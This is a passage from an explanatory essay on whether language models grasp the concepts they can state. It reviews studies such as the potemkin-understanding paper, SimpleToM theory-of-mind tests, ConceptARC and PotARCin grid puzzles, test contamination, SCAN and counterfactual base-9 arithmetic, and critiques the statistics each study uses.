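Another problem is that a potemkin, by definition, requires the model to have passed a keystone, but here it has only answered one multiple-choice question correctly. A blind guess among four options would do that a quarter of the time. Even a person who knows what second cousins are could get third cousins wrong. The 0.62 measures how often a model's grading disagrees with what it meant to write. That is useful to know if anyone plans to let the model check its own work, but for all these reasons it isn't really a lower bound on the rate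 of potemkins.

The critic on LessWrong was puzzled that reasoning models contradicted themselves less than other models in the incoherence test but did no better in this one. For example, o3-mini scored 0.03 for incoherence but 0.66 here. This test may simply be harder, because the model has to find a mistake that it tried to make hard to notice. In the incoherence test, it only has to tell its examples from its non-examples, and a non-example can be as obvious as a limerick offered in place of a haiku.

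### Would people do better?

The argument depends on a comparison with people that nobody has made. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the same tasks to human participants. They say the tasks are easy enough that people wouldn't fail them too, but their evidence is a set of examples they selected to show mistakes people typically wouldn't make. These examples can show that models make such mistakes, but not how often people would make other mistakes on the same tasks.

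They also argue that, by definition, anyone who passes a keystone must be able to use the concept. That is true, but it leaves open whether defining a concept is a keystone for it. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper* objects that students memorise definitions and standard problems to pass exams without understanding much, and that the researchers offer no way to prove that a given set of questions is enough.

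The critic nevertheless guesses that people who can define a concept would go wrong less than 20% to 30% of the time. That seems plausible for haiku but much less obvious for equilibria in which players randomise their strategies, since many students can probably recite that definition without being able to construct a matching game. If people misjudged 20% of the game-theory examples after defining the concept correctly, they would be about as bad as the models, and the exam would work equally well for both.

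Even equal error rates wouldn't show that F<sub>l</sub> and F<sub>h</sub> are the same. The researchers would have to compare which questions people and models got wrong. Pupils who think a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables might get the same score as a model with strange misconceptions about trains, but a teacher could predict only the pupils' next mistakes.

The models are old, and no one seems to have repeated the experiment with newer ones, whose rates might be much lower. But a new model may have new misreadings, so its makers can't assume that an exam that worked for people, or even for earlier models, will work for it.

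### Recognising a belief and using it

More recent evidence of a similar gap comes from tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) distinguishes recognising what someone believes from using that belief to predict or judge what they do. Its main test, SimpleToM, has 1,147 very short stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier.

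Each story comes with three questions, each with two possible answers. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? If she paid, was that reasonable? Someone who sees that Mary can't know about the mould will normally expect her to pay, and won't blame her for it.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, recognised what the characters knew 99.4% of the time. But it averaged only 27.5% on the two questions that required applying the belief, predicting the characters' behaviour correctly 28.9% of the time and judging it correctly 26.2% of the time. Its overall score of 51.5% looks like guessing, but the model was making a systematic mistake, as BERT did on HANS.

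Llama usually answered as though Mary knew about the mould. Saxena and colleagues describe this sort of failure as the model relying on knowledge of the world instead of the information available to the character.

The score of 99.4% also deserves some caution, because the right answer to the awareness question seems always to be "no". Every story is about something a character doesn't know. A model that strongly tended to say "no" would score just as well as one that worked out what Mary knows. To rule that out, the test would need matching stories in which Mary looks inside the can.

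Saxena and colleagues then tried four ways to help the model. First, they told it to think step by step, but they scored its answer immediately, so it apparently had no chance to write the steps out. Second, they reminded the model of its own answer about what Mary knew by putting that answer in the prompt before asking about her behaviour. Third, they gave it one answered question about behaviour from a similar story. Fourth, they combined the reminder with briefly adjusting some added weights, using one such answered question, and undid the adjustment before the next story. The table shows Llama's scores.

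| Help | Recognising what the character knows | Predicting behaviour | Judging behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 28.9% | 26.2% |
| Instruction to think step by step | 100.0% | 32.7% | 38.3% |
| Reminder | 99.2% | 63.2% | 34.0% |
| One answered example | 99.4% | 66.0% | 14.0% |
| Reminder and brief training | 99.8% | 69.7% | 33.7% |

The reminder accounted for most of the improvement in predicting behaviour, and the training added another 6.5 points. But judgments improved much less, and the answered example made them worse. With the best combination, Llama averaged 51.7% on the two applied questions, about what it would get by guessing. Without help, GPT-oss-20B, an OpenAI model, scored 100% for recognition and 69.6% for behaviour but only 3.1% for judgment, so it almost always called the character's action unreasonable. An answered example from a similar story raised its judgment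 score to 26.8%, and one from an unrelated kind of story raised it to 42.2%.

These are small models, and every question was multiple choice. But Saxena and colleagues note that leading models had earlier shown a similar pattern on SimpleToM, scoring over 95% on recognition, under 50% on behaviour and under 25% on judgment. Not every test shows this pattern. On OpenToM, which uses longer stories with several characters, the gap was at most 8.5 points. On DynToM, which follows characters through five scenes, one model did 7.3 points better at explaining how beliefs changed than at identifying them. So models don't always recognise a belief more reliably than they use it, and a tester has to check both.

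### What may lie behind a correct definition

A failure to apply a concept doesn't show that the concept is missing, although the word "potemkin" suggests a façade with nothing behind it. The feverish poet in the earlier example still has the concept of a haiku when she miscounts. Queloz and Beckmann argue that a model can likewise give a disappointing answer because competing signals overrode a sound procedure. On their view, a model contains many partial mechanisms that don't always work together, so it may be able to explain a concept without being able to use it, or use it without being able to explain it.

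Queloz and Beckmann accept that in people we can usually infer one ability from another. Someone who explains a disease well will probably also reason well about its treatment, and someone who can't explain it probably doesn't understand it. They expect critics to reply that the human mind also consists of many processes, and answer that in people the relevant abilities go together reliably enough for the inference to work. This is close to what Mancoridis and colleagues mean when they say that human misunderstandings are few and orderly. But Queloz and Beckmann apply their caution about models to failures as well as successes. If a good definition is weak evidence that a model can apply a concept, then a bad application is also weak evidence that the model gave the definition without understanding it.

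Llama's response to the reminder supports them. Correct predictions more than doubled, even though the reminder was the model's own answer to another question and so added no fact about Mary that the model couldn't already supply. SimpleToM had reported that the same kind of reminder raised GPT-4o's correct predictions from 49.5% to 82.8%. The most natural explanation is that the models could work out what Mary knew and what someone in that position would do, but usually failed to connect the two. It's also possible that the reminder helped only because a line stating that Mary is unaware makes the word "pay" more likely to follow.

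Similar help did much less on DynToM. Saxena and colleagues gave the models a table with the correct beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions for each of the five scenes. Llama's score rose only from 19.7% to 22.0%, and the best model reached just 42.2%. The models couldn't reliably use the facts they were given. Saxena and colleagues therefore leave open whether the remaining failures come from a lack of ability or from a failure to use it. They also point out that improvement with help doesn't prove the model already had the necessary knowledge, particularly when the help includes answered questions.

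The difference matters a lot to a developer, because a model that has the ability but doesn't use it is easy to fix by adding a reminder to every prompt, whereas a missing ability may need new training. It matters less to a user who doesn't know about the reminder and asks Llama what Mary will do. More often than not, the output will be that Mary will report the mould.

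## Do models apply a concept across new puzzles?

Language models' training data includes many definitions of the haiku, so a model may be repeating one when it defines the term correctly. A tester can check whether a model can learn and use a concept by inventing a rule, showing the model a few examples, and asking it to apply the rule to a new case. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, contains 1,000 puzzles of this kind.

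### A puzzle about gray cells

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, called demonstrations. A single rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, describe a simple example with three rows and three columns. Each row has one gray cell, and the position of that cell determines the colour of the whole row in the answer. Suppose the demonstrations show these changes:

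| Row in the first grid | Row in the second grid |
|---|---|
| Gray, black, black | Red, red, red |
| Black, gray, black | Green, green, green |
| Black, black, gray | Yellow, yellow, yellow |

If the new grid has its gray cells on the right in the top row, on the left in the middle row and in the centre of the bottom row, the answer is a yellow row, a red row and a green row. The solver has to produce the whole grid, and one wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

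Chollet wanted the puzzles to require only knowledge that people have from birth or acquire very early. This includes the idea that the world is made of objects, a sense of small quantities, and basic geometry such as symmetry and containment. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills from limited experience. In an ARC puzzle, the demonstrations are the experience and the rule is the skill. A program that needed 10,000 demonstrations of the gray-cell rule might become as accurate as a child who needed three, but it would be much less intelligent by this measure.

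A few demonstrations can't determine a rule, for the same reason that a few sums can't rule out quus. Researchers on another project wrote a program that generates more examples of the gray-cell puzzle. Some of its grids are wider, and in those the rule is to divide each row into three regions and find the odd cell in each. That rule fits every demonstration, but as Beger and colleagues point out, a solver who has seen only three-by-three grids has little reason to think of it. ARC is built on the assumption that people and machines will look for the simplest rule that fits.

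### From 21% to 88%

For years ARC was too hard for machines. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) reports that the winning program in a 2020 competition solved 21% of the hidden puzzles. The program searched for a combination of 142 hand-written grid operations, such as rotating a grid or extracting an object, that reproduced the demonstrations. Its author said he didn't feel this approach brought general AI any closer.

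In late 2024, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% on a different set of ARC puzzles, and 88% when it used more computation on each. People average 64% on one of the public sets. Beger and colleagues describe the original corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, as nearly saturated, meaning the best scores have little room left to rise. That prompted the creation of ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles of the same kind, and ARC-AGI-3, which is interactive.

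### One concept in many puzzles

Even a perfect score on ARC leaves some doubt about which concepts a solver has, because a solver that gets a counting puzzle right may have used another strategy that happened to work on it. Moskvichev and colleagues therefore created ConceptARC, which tests each of sixteen concepts with ten different puzzles. The concepts include "inside and outside", "above and below", "count" and "same and different". Each puzzle has three test grids, which makes 480 in all.

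The puzzles for a concept can look very different. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver keeps only the objects with the same shape. In another, it keeps the lines that run in the same direction. In a third, a gray line divides the grid in two, and the solver copies both parts if they are identical but only the left part if they aren't. A few puzzles turned out to have shortcuts, such as copying the test grid unchanged. But a shortcut that works on one puzzle is unlikely to work on the other nine, so a solver that gets nearly all of them right probably has a broad grasp of the concept.

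People and machines had three guesses at each test grid. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports overall scores of 91% for people, 52% for the program that won the 2020 competition and 25% for GPT-4. Participants could get through the study fastest by pretending to fail, so Moskvichev and colleagues excluded 67 of the 482 from the human score for failing very easy puzzles or giving empty explanations.

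Some people's wrong answers came from carelessness or giving up, but others showed that the person had clearly understood the puzzle. One participant had to copy an object into a blue rectangle and did so correctly, but deleted the original. That answer scores zero, just as a random grid would. The winning program's answer to the same puzzle showed no sign that it was copying anything.

### Right grids and wrong rules

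By 2025, reasoning models did as well as people on at least one version of ConceptARC. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested whether o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 were using the intended concepts. Each model had one attempt at every test grid and had to state its rule in words as well as give the answer.

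The models received the puzzles in two versions, one with pictures, as people see them, and one with text, where each grid was a block of digits (0 for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red and so on). The researchers read the stated rules and sorted them into three groups. Intended rules used the concept the puzzle's designer had in mind, unintended rules fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and incorrect rules didn't fit them.

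In one puzzle, the first grid is a row of coloured cells and the answer is the colour in the middle. A human participant and o3 both stated this rule. Claude's rule was to find the digits that occurred least often, sort them in ascending order and return the second smallest. This fitted the demonstrations and gave the right answer for the test grid. But the digits are arbitrary labels for colours, so the rule would have given different answers to what looks like the same puzzle if someone had numbered the colours differently.

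In another puzzle, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects. Claude's output gave the intended rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size and then by colour code and remove the first two, which fitted the demonstrations but gave a wrong answer for the test grid. o3's rule was to remove all the smallest objects, which didn't fit the demonstrations.

The table shows how often each model produced the right grid and how often it stated the intended rule. In these tests, the models could also run short Python programs. The rule figures for text combine the published rates for right and wrong grids.

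| Model | Text: right grid | Text: intended rule | Pictures: right grid | Pictures: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When the puzzles were given as text, o3 did slightly better than people, who got 73% of the grids right at the first attempt. But o3 gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27% of the grids it got right, and its accuracy overstated its grasp of the intended concepts by about 18 percentage points. Gemini's accuracy overstated its grasp by 14 points. Claude also gave the wrong rule for some of the grids it got right, but its accuracy didn't overstate its grasp, because this was roughly offset by the 30% of its wrong grids for which it stated the intended rule.

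Puzzles about which object lies at the bottom of a stack produced the highest share of unintended rules. In the text version, 71% of the rules that fitted the demonstrations didn't use the intended concept. For one such puzzle, Claude divided the number of cells of each colour by the area of the smallest rectangle around them, and picked the colour with the lowest ratio. An object underneath others has some of its cells covered, so it often has the lowest ratio, but a sparse object on top of the stack could have an even lower one.

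When the puzzles were shown as pictures, all three models gave the intended rule more often than the right grid, so accuracy understated their grasp of the concepts. They often got the size of the grid wrong, put objects slightly out of place or confused colours. Such visual errors appeared in about half of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. A model that gives the correct rule, such as "remove the top and bottom objects", but draws a grid with one column too few has probably understood the puzzle.

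The length of the answer also mattered. In puzzles about cleaning up stray cells, the solver has to reproduce the whole grid except for the cells it removes. On the text version of these puzzles, o3 got 47% right, compared with 89% for people. Counting puzzles often need only a single row or column as the answer, and o3 scored 80% on them, compared with 61% for people. We can't conclude from these scores that o3 understands counting better than people do, or that it barely understands cleaning up.

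### How good is the comparison with people?

Beger and colleagues report that only about 7% of people's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 27% of o3's. But the graders couldn't classify the rules behind another 19% of people's correct grids, because the rules were missing or unclear. Excluding those grids raises the human figure to 9%. Counting all of their rules as unintended or incorrect would raise it to 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since many participants may not have bothered to explain themselves, but the size of the gap between people and o3 still depends heavily on the missing data.

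People also saw the puzzles as pictures, whereas the models did well only with digits. Someone who had to solve the puzzles from blocks of digits might start noticing patterns in the digits too, but nobody has tried this. The researchers reply that they are questioning the inference from a high score to humanlike concepts, which people made because of the models' scores on the digit version.

Grading rules takes judgment. When four graders independently classified 192 rules, any two of them agreed on 85% on average. The model's answer grid matched its stated rule in over 90% of cases, even when both were wrong. This is good evidence that the model used the rules it stated, though it could also have worked out an answer in some other way and then found a rule to fit it.

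The models' rules were not very stable either. When the researchers ran 48 of the test grids three times, each model's overall scores hardly changed, but its rule fell into the same group all three times for only about 55% of the grids. A model that states the intended rule on one run may state a shortcut for the same puzzle on another. It therefore makes more sense to report how often a model finds the concept than whether it has found it.

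### Ten test grids for every rule

ConceptARC has only three test grids per puzzle, and it has been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on it. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a program that generates new puzzles from three parts. A layout says what the grid contains, a selector picks out some of the objects, and an action changes them. For example, the layout might be a hollow yellow rectangle with red dots inside and around it. If the selector picks the dots inside the rectangle and the action turns them green, the puzzle is about inside and outside. If the selector instead picks the dots above some object, the puzzle is about above and below.

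The researchers used this program to create ConceptARC-100, which has 100 puzzles for each of the sixteen concepts, or 1,600 in total. Each puzzle has three demonstrations and ten test grids, which they call queries. A reviewer found inconsistent or ambiguous rules in 6.2% of the puzzles, and the researchers corrected them. An annotator who didn't know the intended concept picked the right one out of sixteen for 96.75% of the puzzles.

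Among the eight reasoning models tested, all with public weights, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B did best, answering 63.48% of the queries correctly. It got at least one query right in 93.21% of the puzzles, but all ten right in only 23.17%.

The 23.17% looks very poor beside the 63.48%, but some drop is inevitable. If the model had the same chance of answering every query and its successes were independent, it would get all ten right in

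0.6348<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.011

or about 1% of the puzzles. The actual figure is more than twenty times higher. The same assumption predicts that the model would get all ten wrong in only one puzzle in 24,000, but it did so in 6.8% of them. Its right answers cluster in some puzzles and its wrong answers in others.

We would expect this if the model sometimes works out a rule and then applies it repeatedly, but also if some puzzles are just easier than others. A shortcut that works on all ten queries would also produce a perfect set. The queries vary in colour and arrangement, which makes such a shortcut less likely but doesn't rule it out.

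Slips explain part of the gap between 23% and 63%. Suppose the model either finds the rule of a puzzle and then answers each query correctly with probability a, or doesn't find the rule and gets everything wrong. If q is the share of puzzles in which it finds the rule, the two published figures give

q × a = 0.6348 and q × a<sup>10</sup> = 0.2317

The solution is a ≈ 0.89 and q ≈ 0.71. On this account, the model would understand 71% of the puzzles, far more than the 23% it completes, and would slip on about one query in nine in those puzzles. But it would then get at least one query right in only about 71% of the puzzles, whereas it actually does so in 93%, so in many puzzles it must get some queries right in another way.

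A model that gets only some of a puzzle's queries right may have found a rule that works only for those queries. In the gray-cell puzzle, a model that had learned what happens to gray cells on the left and in the middle, but not on the right, would still solve every grid without a gray cell on the right. Or the model may have learned the full rule but made mistakes on some queries because their grids were larger. The scores alone don't distinguish a partial rule from a full rule applied unreliably. The researchers could learn more by checking whether the wrong answers in a puzzle all break the rule in the same way.

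The queries were mostly fair. In 68.88% of the puzzles, at least one model solved each query, so all ten must have been solvable from the demonstrations. But Mondorf and colleagues don't report how often people get all ten right. People got 73% of the original ConceptARC grids right on the first attempt, so they would not complete every puzzle.

### Easy and hard concepts

Qwen's scores varied a lot between concepts. It correctly answered 83% of the queries about the centre of something and 73% of those about above and below, but only 40% of those about order, 36% of those about same and different, and 33% of those about counting. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that models do well when a rule depends on position in the grid and worse when they have to compare objects with one another.

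The same model got 91% of the counting queries right on the original ConceptARC, but its drop to 33% on the new puzzles is poor evidence that it can't count. In the original puzzles, the solver usually gives the count as a separate bar of cells, while in the new ones the solver has to draw it as coloured bars or stripes over the existing grid. A model that can count five objects may still draw the fifth stripe in the wrong place.

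Qwen's overall score was also higher on the original puzzles, at 86.67%. Mondorf and colleagues think the new puzzles are no harder for a person, and perhaps easier, and suspect that some models had seen the old ones in training. This is plausible, but the change in the counting puzzles shows that their judgment of difficulty may not match how hard a puzzle is for a model.

They also trained VARC, a much smaller network, from scratch on the three demonstrations of each puzzle. It answered 17.59% of the queries and completed 2% of the puzzles. With 24 demonstrations per puzzle, it answered 77.4% of the queries and completed 58.3% of the puzzles, which is better than any of the large models. It then has the best grasp of these rules if we judge only by the final score, but Chollet's measure penalizes it for needing eight times as many examples as the large models had in the prompt.

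### How the models group the puzzles

Mondorf and colleagues also examined activity inside the models. They recorded each layer's activity vector just after a model read the last of the three demonstrations. To reduce the influence of any particular grids, they repeated this with eight sets of demonstrations for each puzzle and averaged the vectors. They then checked which puzzles had similar vectors.

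One puzzle might involve recolouring objects inside a container, another recolouring objects above a line, and a third moving objects. The first two share an action, and the third has a different one. The researchers calculated how often a puzzle's vector was closer to that of a puzzle with the same action than to that of a puzzle with a different action. A result of 50% would mean that the vectors did not reflect the action at all. The researchers did the same for layouts, selectors and the sixteen concepts.

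In Qwen's early layers, puzzles with similar layouts were closest together. In later layers, the action mattered most, peaking at 73.4%. In the layer where it peaked, the figures were 64.5% for concepts, 62.5% for layouts and 57.7% for selectors. The order was the same in VARC, but the gap between actions (86.2%) and concepts (70.8%) was wider. Both models grouped the puzzles more by what the solver has to do than by the concepts ConceptARC was designed to test.

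Puzzles with the same action might be grouped together just because they look alike. To check this, the researchers restricted the comparison to puzzles with the same type of layout and similar grid sizes, colours and numbers of changed cells. Qwen's peak fell only from 73.4% to 71.6%. Comparing the visible features alone, without the model, gave about 60%. So the grouping reflects more than the visible features they measured.

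The models may still have a concept of "inside". Each puzzle has both an action and a concept, and a vector may represent both but reflect the action more strongly. In VARC, puzzles about expanding the edges of objects formed one large group, within which the puzzles about objects inside a region were separate from those about objects outside it. A person sorting the puzzles into piles might also put all the recolouring puzzles together.

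The larger limitation is that these results are correlational. They show that the vectors contain information about the action, but not that the model uses it to produce its answer. Mondorf and colleagues suggest testing this by moving a vector closer to another group and checking whether the model then performs that group's action. They haven't done this for ConceptARC-100.

### Five uses of one rule

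A person who has understood the gray-cell puzzle can do more than fill in a new grid. PotARCin, whose name refers to potemkins, tests whether models can too. Beger and colleagues took the 400 puzzles of the public ARC-AGI-1 training set and added five tasks to the standard one. Using the gray-cell puzzle as an example, a model has to:

- write a Python program that turns any grid of this kind into its answer (definition)
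- look at five pairs of grids and say which of them follow the rule (classification)
- invent a new pair that follows the rule (generation)
- repair a pair that breaks it, for example because a row with a gray cell on the left has turned green (editing)
- look at an answer, such as a yellow row above two red ones, and supply a grid that leads to it (inversion)

Each task starts in a new conversation with the same demonstrations. A computer does all the marking, using two programs for each puzzle. One generates new examples, and the other calculates the right answer for any grid. The model passes a puzzle only if it succeeds at all five tasks, and in classification it must classify all five pairs correctly.

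The table shows the results for five models, averaged over two runs. The last column is the product of each model's pass rates on the five tasks, which is how often the model would pass all five if its results on the tasks were independent.

| Model | Standard task | All five tasks | All five if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 30.2% |
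| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 34.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 8.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 20.1% |

The three proprietary models, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, scored between 84% and 89% on the standard task. The five models passed all of the other five tasks on between 21% and 58% of the puzzles. Gemini and Claude differed by less than two points on the standard task, but by more than twenty on the combined measure. Kimi had the lowest standard score, yet it passed the combined measure almost twice as often as MiniMax.

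As with the ten queries, much of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass every task. A model that passes each task 80% of the time will pass all five only 33% of the time if the tasks are independent. Every model scored between 7 and 19 points above the rate expected from independent tasks. A model that succeeds at one use of a rule is therefore more likely to succeed at the others, either because it has grasped the rule or because the puzzle is easy.

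Beger and colleagues tested whether five different tasks reveal more failures than one task repeated five times, using twenty puzzles for which GPT-5.4 had already passed all five tasks. When the model did the five tasks again, it failed at least one of them 25.5% of the time. When it did one task five times, it failed at least once 20.2% of the time, averaged over the tasks. The researchers treat this difference as the main practical argument for varying the tasks. But when they left out the generation task, the figures were practically the same, at 15.0% and 14.4%. Most of these failures seem to come from general unreliability, and few show that the model can use the rule in one way but not in another.

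### Does a model follow its own program?

Since the definition is a working program, the researchers could compare its output with the model's other answers. They selected cases where the program was correct on the puzzle's original examples. In these cases, the program's output matched 99.1% of the model's correct answers to other tasks, but only 21.1% of its wrong ones. They conclude that models often contradict a rule they have correctly formalised.

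That conclusion is right, but the 21.1% agreement adds little to it, because a program that states the rule correctly will normally disagree with any wrong answer. The low agreement does rule out the possibility that the model had a consistent rule that differed from the official one. We learn more from how often the model went wrong after writing a correct program. According to the published counts, it then got 7% of the verdicts wrong in classification, 16% of the pairs in generation and 10% of the grids in inversion.

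These rates are much lower than those Mancoridis and colleagues found for literary and psychological concepts, where models misjudged about 27% of examples after defining the concept correctly. The two studies aren't directly comparable, since the PotARCin models are newer and a program that passes tests is a more demanding definition than a sentence. Even so, when a model wrote a correct program for a puzzle, that was fairly good evidence that it would also classify pairs correctly.

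The evidence was weaker for unfamiliar puzzles. The ARC-AGI-1 training set is public, and some of the models' makers have reportedly trained on it, so Beger and colleagues wrote fifty new puzzles, called P-ARC. The standard scores ranged from 17% for Kimi to 64% for Claude, and each model passed all five tasks on only 1% to 8% of the puzzles. Even when models wrote a correct program, they misjudged 19% of the pairs in classification and got 40% of their own new pairs and 30% of the inversions wrong. These last three percentages are based on few cases, because models rarely wrote a correct program.

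The models were especially poor at recognising human mistakes. Some of the invalid pairs in P-ARC came from failed attempts by the puzzle designers' colleagues, and the designers made up others. The models accepted between 47% and 71% of these human mistakes as correct. They were much better at spotting most of the errors that a computer had introduced. A plausible human mistake often follows a rule close to the right one, so it is a better test of whether the model has the exact rule.

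### Effort, ambiguity and people

The researchers ran most of the models at low reasoning effort to save money, which probably lowered the scores. When they ran Claude without a reasoning budget, its combined score on the public puzzles fell from 37.6% to 21.8%, and more effort might well have raised it. Newer models have appeared since. The results show how these models behaved at these settings and don't establish a limit on what models can do.

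Ambiguous rules are a more serious problem, because a model can lose marks for a rule that fits every demonstration. In classification, the official program decides which pairs are valid, but a pair it rejects may follow another reasonable rule. When the researchers tested the models' programs on examples from the project that reads the rules more broadly, as with the wider gray-cell grids, only about 3% passed. They didn't count this against the models, since nobody could have inferred the broader rules from the demonstrations. Smaller ambiguities may remain in the official rules, but they can't easily explain why a model writes a correct program and then gets the inversion wrong, because the inversion has to satisfy the rule the model wrote.

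Nobody has given the five tasks to a group of ordinary people. For P-ARC, the researchers showed each puzzle to one or more colleagues, usually two or three, and kept it if at least one of them produced the right grid, sometimes after several attempts. This shows that the standard task is possible, but not how many people could do it, and it doesn't cover the other five tasks. Most people can't write a Python program, so they would have to give the definition in words.

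People who understood a rule would also make slips. If someone passed each of the five tasks 90% of the time, independently of the others, they would pass all five in

0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.59

or 59% of the puzzles, which is almost exactly Gemini's score on the public set. The 1% to 8% on the new puzzles is harder to explain by slips. To pass 8% of the puzzles through slips alone, a person would have to fail each task about 40% of the time. That seems too often for someone who has understood the rule, but without a human study we can't say how many people would have understood it.

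## How do models handle new combinations, altered rules and invented languages?

The models Beger and colleagues tested did worse on new grid puzzles than on ones that had been public for years, perhaps partly because they had trained on the old ones. A language model trains on much of the web, so anyone testing whether it can extend a concept first has to decide what counts as new to it.

### What makes a case new

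A haiku written this morning is new, but it may closely resemble thousands of haiku in the training data. New combinations, altered rules and invented languages are more demanding kinds of novelty, and each rules out a different way for a model to score well without grasping the concept.

| What is new | Example | A method that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| The case | A haiku written this morning in the usual style | Looking up stored verdicts |
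| The surface | A familiar haiku printed on a single line | Counting lines |
| The combination | A haiku in the form of a recipe, for a model that has seen haiku and recipes only separately | Recalling a similar poem |
| The rule | A "haiku" whose middle line must have eight syllables | Applying the usual rule |
| The whole system | A verse form that the tester has invented and describes in a paragraph | Imitating examples of the form |

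A changed rule or an invented system gives a model less chance to rely on remembered examples. But it also adds work that has little to do with the concept, such as keeping track of an odd instruction and overriding a habit. Stranger cases therefore make a right answer stronger evidence that the model grasps the concept, but they also make it harder to tell why a model got one wrong.

### Keeping the test out of the training data

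Contamination means that questions from a test, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share m of the questions and gets a share a of the others right. Its score is then

m + (1 − m) × a

If m is 0.3 and a is 0.6, the model scores 72%, although it would get only 60% on fresh questions from the same source.

One defence is to keep the questions private, but then outsiders can't check them for mistakes, and testing a company's model over the internet still reveals the questions to the company. Another is to use material from after the model's training data ends, as Mancoridis and colleagues did with recent poetry competitions. That works only if the tester knows the cutoff date and the new material isn't a reworking of something older.

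A tester can also write a program that generates new questions, like the one behind ConceptARC-100. A model can't have memorised the answer to a question that didn't exist when it was trained, but its developer can train it on thousands of questions from the same program. The model would then be good at that type of question, but the skill might not carry over to other types.

Finally, a tester can search the training data. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, looked for 19 characteristic strings from their test in eight large collections of training text. They found only one of the strings, which appeared a handful of times in unrelated contexts. A search like this can miss paraphrases, and it can't cover data that companies keep private. Zimmerman and colleagues therefore say their checks make exposure much less likely but can't rule it out.

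### New combinations of familiar parts

Someone who knows what "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" mean also knows what "jump twice" means. In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether neural networks can make the same inference, using SCAN, an artificial set of about 20,000 commands built from a few verbs and modifiers. The network reads a command such as "walk twice" and has to output the sequence of actions, WALK WALK.

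When Lake and Baroni divided the commands between training and test at random, their best networks got more than 99% of the test commands right. They then trained networks on "jump" by itself and on the other verbs in all their combinations. When tested on combinations with "jump", such as "jump twice", the best network got about 1% right. When "turn left" was the verb trained only by itself, the networks got about 90% right, probably because turning left is also part of the right answer to other commands, such as "walk left". The networks had learned how to use the actions they had seen in combinations, but not a general meaning of "twice".

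Lake and Baroni reported in 2023 that they had got round this by training a network on a long series of tiny invented languages. Word meanings changed from one language to the next, so memorising them didn't help. In each language, the network saw a few examples and had to interpret new combinations. On a test of this kind, it got about 80% of the answers right, roughly the same as people, and made some of the same kinds of mistakes. It still failed on SCAN commands that needed longer outputs than any it had practised.

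The later result shows that the failure isn't inherent to neural networks. But we can't infer much from either result about today's language models, because their training data contains "jump" in many combinations and could include SCAN itself.

### Familiar tasks with a changed rule

A counterfactual task is a familiar task with a rule changed, so that the remembered answer is wrong. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues popularised the term in 2023 with *Reasoning or Reciting?*. Its tasks included chess with the starting positions of knights and bishops swapped, and a version of Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero.

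A simple example of an altered rule is addition in base 9. Ordinary numbers are in base 10, where the second digit from the right counts tens. In base 9 it counts nines, and the only digits are 0 to 8. In base 9, 47 + 36 is 84. The last digits, 7 and 6, add up to thirteen, which is one nine and four left over, so the answer ends in 4 and the 1 is carried. Then 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, which gives the first digit. Someone who forgot to use base 9 would answer 83.

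The tester has to choose the sums carefully, because many have the same answer in both bases. For example, 23 + 14 is 37 either way, since neither column reaches nine. If the tester picks two-digit base-9 numbers at random, the share of sums like this is

(45 / 81) × (28 / 64) ≈ 0.24

because 45 of the 81 possible pairs of last digits, and 28 of the 64 possible pairs of first digits, add up to less than nine. A model that ignored the instruction completely could therefore get 24%.

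GPT-4 was almost perfect at two-digit sums in base 10 and much worse in base 9. On most of the other tasks, too, models did better than chance with the changed rule but clearly worse than with the usual one. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models' skills were partly general and partly tied to the familiar version. To check that a model had understood the change at all, they also asked simple questions, such as which number comes after 18 in base 9. (It is 20.)

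People who understand addition would also do worse in base 9, so a lower score after a rule change doesn't by itself show that a model lacks the concept. *Reasoning test expamples*, a press image caption on EurekAlert!, summarises experiments in which Lampinen and colleagues kept the logic of a problem the same but changed what it was about. Both people and models generally reasoned more accurately about realistic rules than about arbitrary ones.

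A milder test changes a problem's details but keeps its rules. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues turned a hundred school arithmetic problems into templates, called GSM-Symbolic, that a program could fill with new names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, though the strongest hardly changed. A small drop is weak evidence of memorising, because larger numbers also make sums harder. Scores fell much more when the researchers added an irrelevant remark, by tens of percentage points for some models. For example, a poet writes 12 haiku on Monday and 15 on Tuesday, four of them about frogs, and the question is how many she wrote. The answer is 27, but in problems like this, models often subtracted the irrelevant number.

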